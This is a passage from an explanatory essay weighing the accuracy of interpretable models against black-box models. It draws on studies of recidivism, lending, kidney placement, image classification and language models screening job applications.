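| Share of the 20 human raters predicting a new offence | 0.240 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 0.203 to 0.222 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Boosted trees | 0.196 to 0.217 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

The crowd's probabilities were barely better than answering 50% every time, mostly because the raters agreed too often, which made them look more certain than they should have been. The ranges for the two models are 95% intervals over repeated random samples of defendants. The boosted trees may be slightly better than the logistic regression, but the ranges overlap almost completely. A complex model has few complicated patterns to find in only seven facts.

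*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) used more detailed criminal histories from Broward County and the state of Kentucky. It tested models on 12 problems, predicting six kinds of crime over both six months and two years, and counted someone as a recidivist only if a court convicted them on the new charge. The black boxes did not do significantly better than the interpretable models on any of the 12. The interpretable models included point scores from RiskSLIM and Explainable Boosting Machines, and several of them beat both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment.

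Rudin co-wrote the study, so a sceptic might want another team to repeat it. Local training data could also explain why the new models beat the two existing tools, since models trained in one state predicted less accurately in the other. Neither point much weakens the comparison with black boxes, which were trained on the same local records. Rudin's claim therefore looks right for recidivism.

### Credit

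The best-known evidence from lending is FICO's 2018 competition, in which the additive model from Rudin's team matched the black boxes. The dataset has 23 facts about each of 10,459 borrowers, and the task is to predict whether a borrower will repay within two years (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022, *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*).

A competition is a fairly demanding test because other entrants had every reason to build the best black box they could. But this one used a single small dataset, and FICO had already condensed each borrower's file into a few meaningful summaries. One of the 23 inputs was an outside risk score, so another model had already done part of the prediction. An applicant could follow how the additive model used that score without knowing how the score was calculated.

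Other lending studies do find a gap. In the simulation by Blattner and colleagues, boosted trees predicted default considerably better than a short linear regression. The trees probably benefited from a much larger dataset than FICO's, but their lead also looks bigger because the regression was so simple. The study cannot separate the two effects.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports a much smaller gap on 1,000 German loan applications. Boosted trees had an F1 score of 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 1. Scores in the paper's experiments could vary by up to 0.03 between test samples, so the difference may be due to chance.

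### What a small gap costs a lender

A difference of 0.01 in AUC sounds negligible, but its cost depends on how many people a lender scores. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan and 20,000 of them would default. Suppose also that the risk scores of repayers and defaulters form two bell curves of the same width, with the defaulters' curve further to the right. Then

**AUC = Φ(d/√2)**

where d is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 1.19, and an AUC of 0.79 to a distance of 1.14.

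The lender can hold either the number of loans or the number of defaults constant. The results, rounded, are:

| | Black box, AUC 0.80 | Interpretable model, AUC 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults if the lender approves 75,000 loans | 8,260 | 8,540 |
| Loans to people who repay, if the lender accepts 8,260 defaults | 66,740 | 65,720 |

A less accurate model harms loan applicants as well as the lender. If the lender makes the same number of loans with either model, the interpretable one leads to about 280 more defaults. If each default costs $5,000, the lender loses another $1.4 million. The 280 extra defaulters also take the place of 280 applicants who would have repaid. If the lender instead tightens its cut-off to keep defaults where they were, it refuses another 1,000 or so applicants who would have repaid.

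A lender with 1,000 applicants would see about three more defaults with the less accurate model and probably never notice. It would also struggle to measure the gap, because in a test on 1,000 borrowers, an AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the difference between the models. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise, but the lender could still easily pick the worse one.

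The example assumes that every file is correct. If a public scorecard let a few hundred wrongly refused applicants in every 100,000 find mistakes in their files and get their loans, the less accurate model could do as well in practice as the more accurate one. None of the accuracy studies counts such corrections.

### Comparisons across many datasets

One dataset can be unusual, so several groups have run the same models on large collections of datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early example by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection.

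In the most relevant modern comparison, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

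The word "strict" matters because the finding contradicts only the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. They may still be less accurate on some datasets. In the September 2026 test by Selbæk and Hammer, for instance, the additive models' average AUC was 0.017 below that of the black boxes, a larger gap than in the lending example.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 216 datasets and over 700,000 training runs. It tested 16 interpretable methods but no black boxes, so its results cannot show the size of the accuracy gap between the two, though they are useful for choosing among interpretable models. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short equations usually did best at predicting quantities, such as prices. For yes-or-no predictions, which most of the decisions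 discussed here involve, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in predicting which method would do best on it.

A lender that tries one interpretable method, gets a poor result and turns to a black box has little evidence that the black box was necessary, because another interpretable method might have done better. Trying several methods takes time, though, and Billa and colleagues found that the methods that do the most to keep a model short take much longer to train.

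Black boxes have also improved. Tabular foundation models need little or no tuning for a new task, and Miftachov and colleagues report that a recent one, TabPFN-2.5, performs as well as complicated combinations of models that take four hours to tune. Matching the boosted trees of a few years ago therefore no longer means matching the best available black box. They also report that KernelICL, their partly interpretable foundation model, performed on par with other foundation models on 55 datasets, but this does not show whether a fully interpretable model could perform as well.

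### Kidneys that are hard to place

A study of kidney donation shows that a small average gap in accuracy can hide a large one for some cases. In the US, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they look for a patient who will accept it. They can place a kidney faster by offering it out of order, but that passes over patients with a higher priority.

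Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict the probability, p, that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and a penalty of 0.5 to moving an easy one out of it. The expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for leaving it. These are equal when p is two thirds, so a coordinator should leave the normal order when p is below two thirds.

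They used two sets of readable rules, one from a single decision tree and one of 80 rules that they extracted from a larger model. Each rule came with a 99% confidence interval for p. A set of rules gave an answer only when the interval lay entirely above or entirely below two thirds. If the two sets contradicted each other, or neither gave an answer, boosted trees made the decision. This is how the rules compared with using boosted trees for everything, on 21,574 test kidneys:

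| Kidneys | Share of total | Accuracy, boosted trees | Accuracy, rules | Extra cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules gave the same answer | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree gave an answer | 7.8% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 28.0% |
| Only the 80 rules gave an answer | 6.4% | 65.3% | 60.6% | 20.0% |
| Left to the boosted trees | 6.5% | 70.4% | – | – |
| All kidneys | 100% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 9.1% |

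For four in five kidneys, the rules were almost as accurate as the black box. About two thirds of the rules' extra error came from the one in seven kidneys for which only one set of rules produced an answer. Most of the kidneys with uncertain results were of middling quality, which makes the choice difficult for any model.

The difference could matter to patients. Among 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that went unused, the boosted trees would have flagged 2,079 for faster placement and the rules 1,920, so the rules would have missed 159 more kidneys that might have been transplanted.

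But the models learned from what doctors had accepted, and some of those choices may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical research, and it suggested reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Doctors have often refused these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that many work well after transplant. A black box that predicted these refusals perfectly would be more accurate but would repeat the mistake, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Doctors have not yet confirmed the agent's suggestions, so it is still uncertain whether having readable rules helped find real mistakes.

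The gap might also shrink with better rules. The decision tree came from CART, the greedy method that Rudin and colleagues criticise, and Pollack and colleagues did not try an additive model with flexible curves.

### Images and text

The discussion so far concerns tabular data. A model given photographs has to learn features such as eyes or wings from the images themselves.

Prototype networks are the best-known attempt to make that process readable. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, described one in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network compares patches of a new photograph with patches stored from its training photographs and adds up points for each resemblance. It may classify a bird as a particular species because the head resembles one stored patch and the wing another. On photographs of 200 bird species, the prototype networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate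 than ordinary versions of the same networks. Several prototype networks combined were about as accurate as the best black boxes of the time.

That was a real achievement, but prototype networks are only partly interpretable. A person can check the points, but a neural network still determines which patches count as similar, so these networks are black boxes by the standard applied earlier to tabular foundation models. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing a photograph in a way people can barely see could change which patches the network matched.

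Matching a black box's accuracy is even harder with language. Employers increasingly use language models to read job applications, and nobody has built an interpretable model that reads a CV as well. A scorecard could give points for particular words, but the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For example, "managed a team of twelve" and "reported to the manager of a team of twelve" share most of their words but describe different roles. A language model distinguishes them using billions of numerical weights, none of which has a plain meaning by itself.

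Researchers have tried to work out afterwards what those weights do, but a full account has proved very difficult. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of language models was moving away from that goal, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic uses some of them to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An employer with far less access has little hope of giving a rejected applicant a complete account of what the model computed.

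The employer could avoid part of the problem by using a language model to extract facts from each application, such as years of experience and qualifications, and a public scorecard to turn them into points. The language model would still be a black box, but the applicant could compare the extracted facts with her CV and correct any errors. The scorecard would miss anything the extracted facts leave out, such as the quality of a writing sample, and only a test on real applicants could show how much that matters.

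### Why the two sides read the same results differently

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of opponent. Elhadri and colleagues tested the same models on the German loan applications and on a much larger dataset, where the task is to predict the type of forest that covers a piece of land. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | German loans | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.716 | 0.942 |
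| Random forest (black box) | 0.657 | 0.838 |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.701 | 0.476 |
| Single decision tree (interpretable) | 0.645 | 0.844 |

Whether the interpretable model wins depends on which models are compared. Logistic regression beat a random forest on the loans but did far worse than boosted trees on the forest data, where a single decision tree beat the random forest. The fair comparison is between the best model of each kind, and there the black box leads by 0.015 on the loans and by almost 0.1 on the forest data. This fits Rudin's view that the gap is small where chance plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in whether someone repays a loan.

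Tuning can produce the same effect less visibly. Zschech and colleagues, several of whom later worked on the Kruschel study, ran all their models with default or recommended settings. This treats every model alike but favours those with good defaults. The later study's long search for settings makes its results more convincing. Papers that introduce a new method deserve more caution, because researchers know best how to tune their own method.

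The two sides also count different things as interpretable. Billa and colleagues include the nearest-neighbour method, which has no formula and predicts whatever happened in the most similar past cases. Elhadri and colleagues call their own neural network "fully interpretable" because it converts its internal features into rules. It scored 0.700 on the German loans, level with logistic regression, but a person would have to read an average of 19 rules to follow one decision, and 115 on the forest data. The rules also come from a separate step after training, and the method cannot always find a rule for every feature. Under such a loose definition, the accuracy gap almost disappears, but so does much of the reason for wanting an interpretable model. The gap will often be larger if the model has to be short enough to fit on an index card.

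A model that counts as interpretable because of its form may not be easier for users to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked people to carry out tasks with models for public policy problems and measured how well they could explain the models. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The interpretable models were no easier to explain than the black boxes, possibly because extra information about a model confused people. An organisation that gives up accuracy for a model its staff can understand may therefore gain nothing, although a readable model can still help an outside examiner or an applicant with time to study it.

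The average accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes is a poor guide to any particular decision. If interpretable models match black boxes on 18 of 20 datasets and do much worse on the other two, the average gap may be small, but a hospital whose patients resemble those in one of the two could still lose a lot of accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. A vendor would also be wrong to cite an average gap across unrelated datasets as proof that its own product needs to be a black box. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model, then trying an additive model and then something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. A lender that did this would learn the size of the gap for its own applicants, and Rudin's weaker rule would require it to publish that figure.
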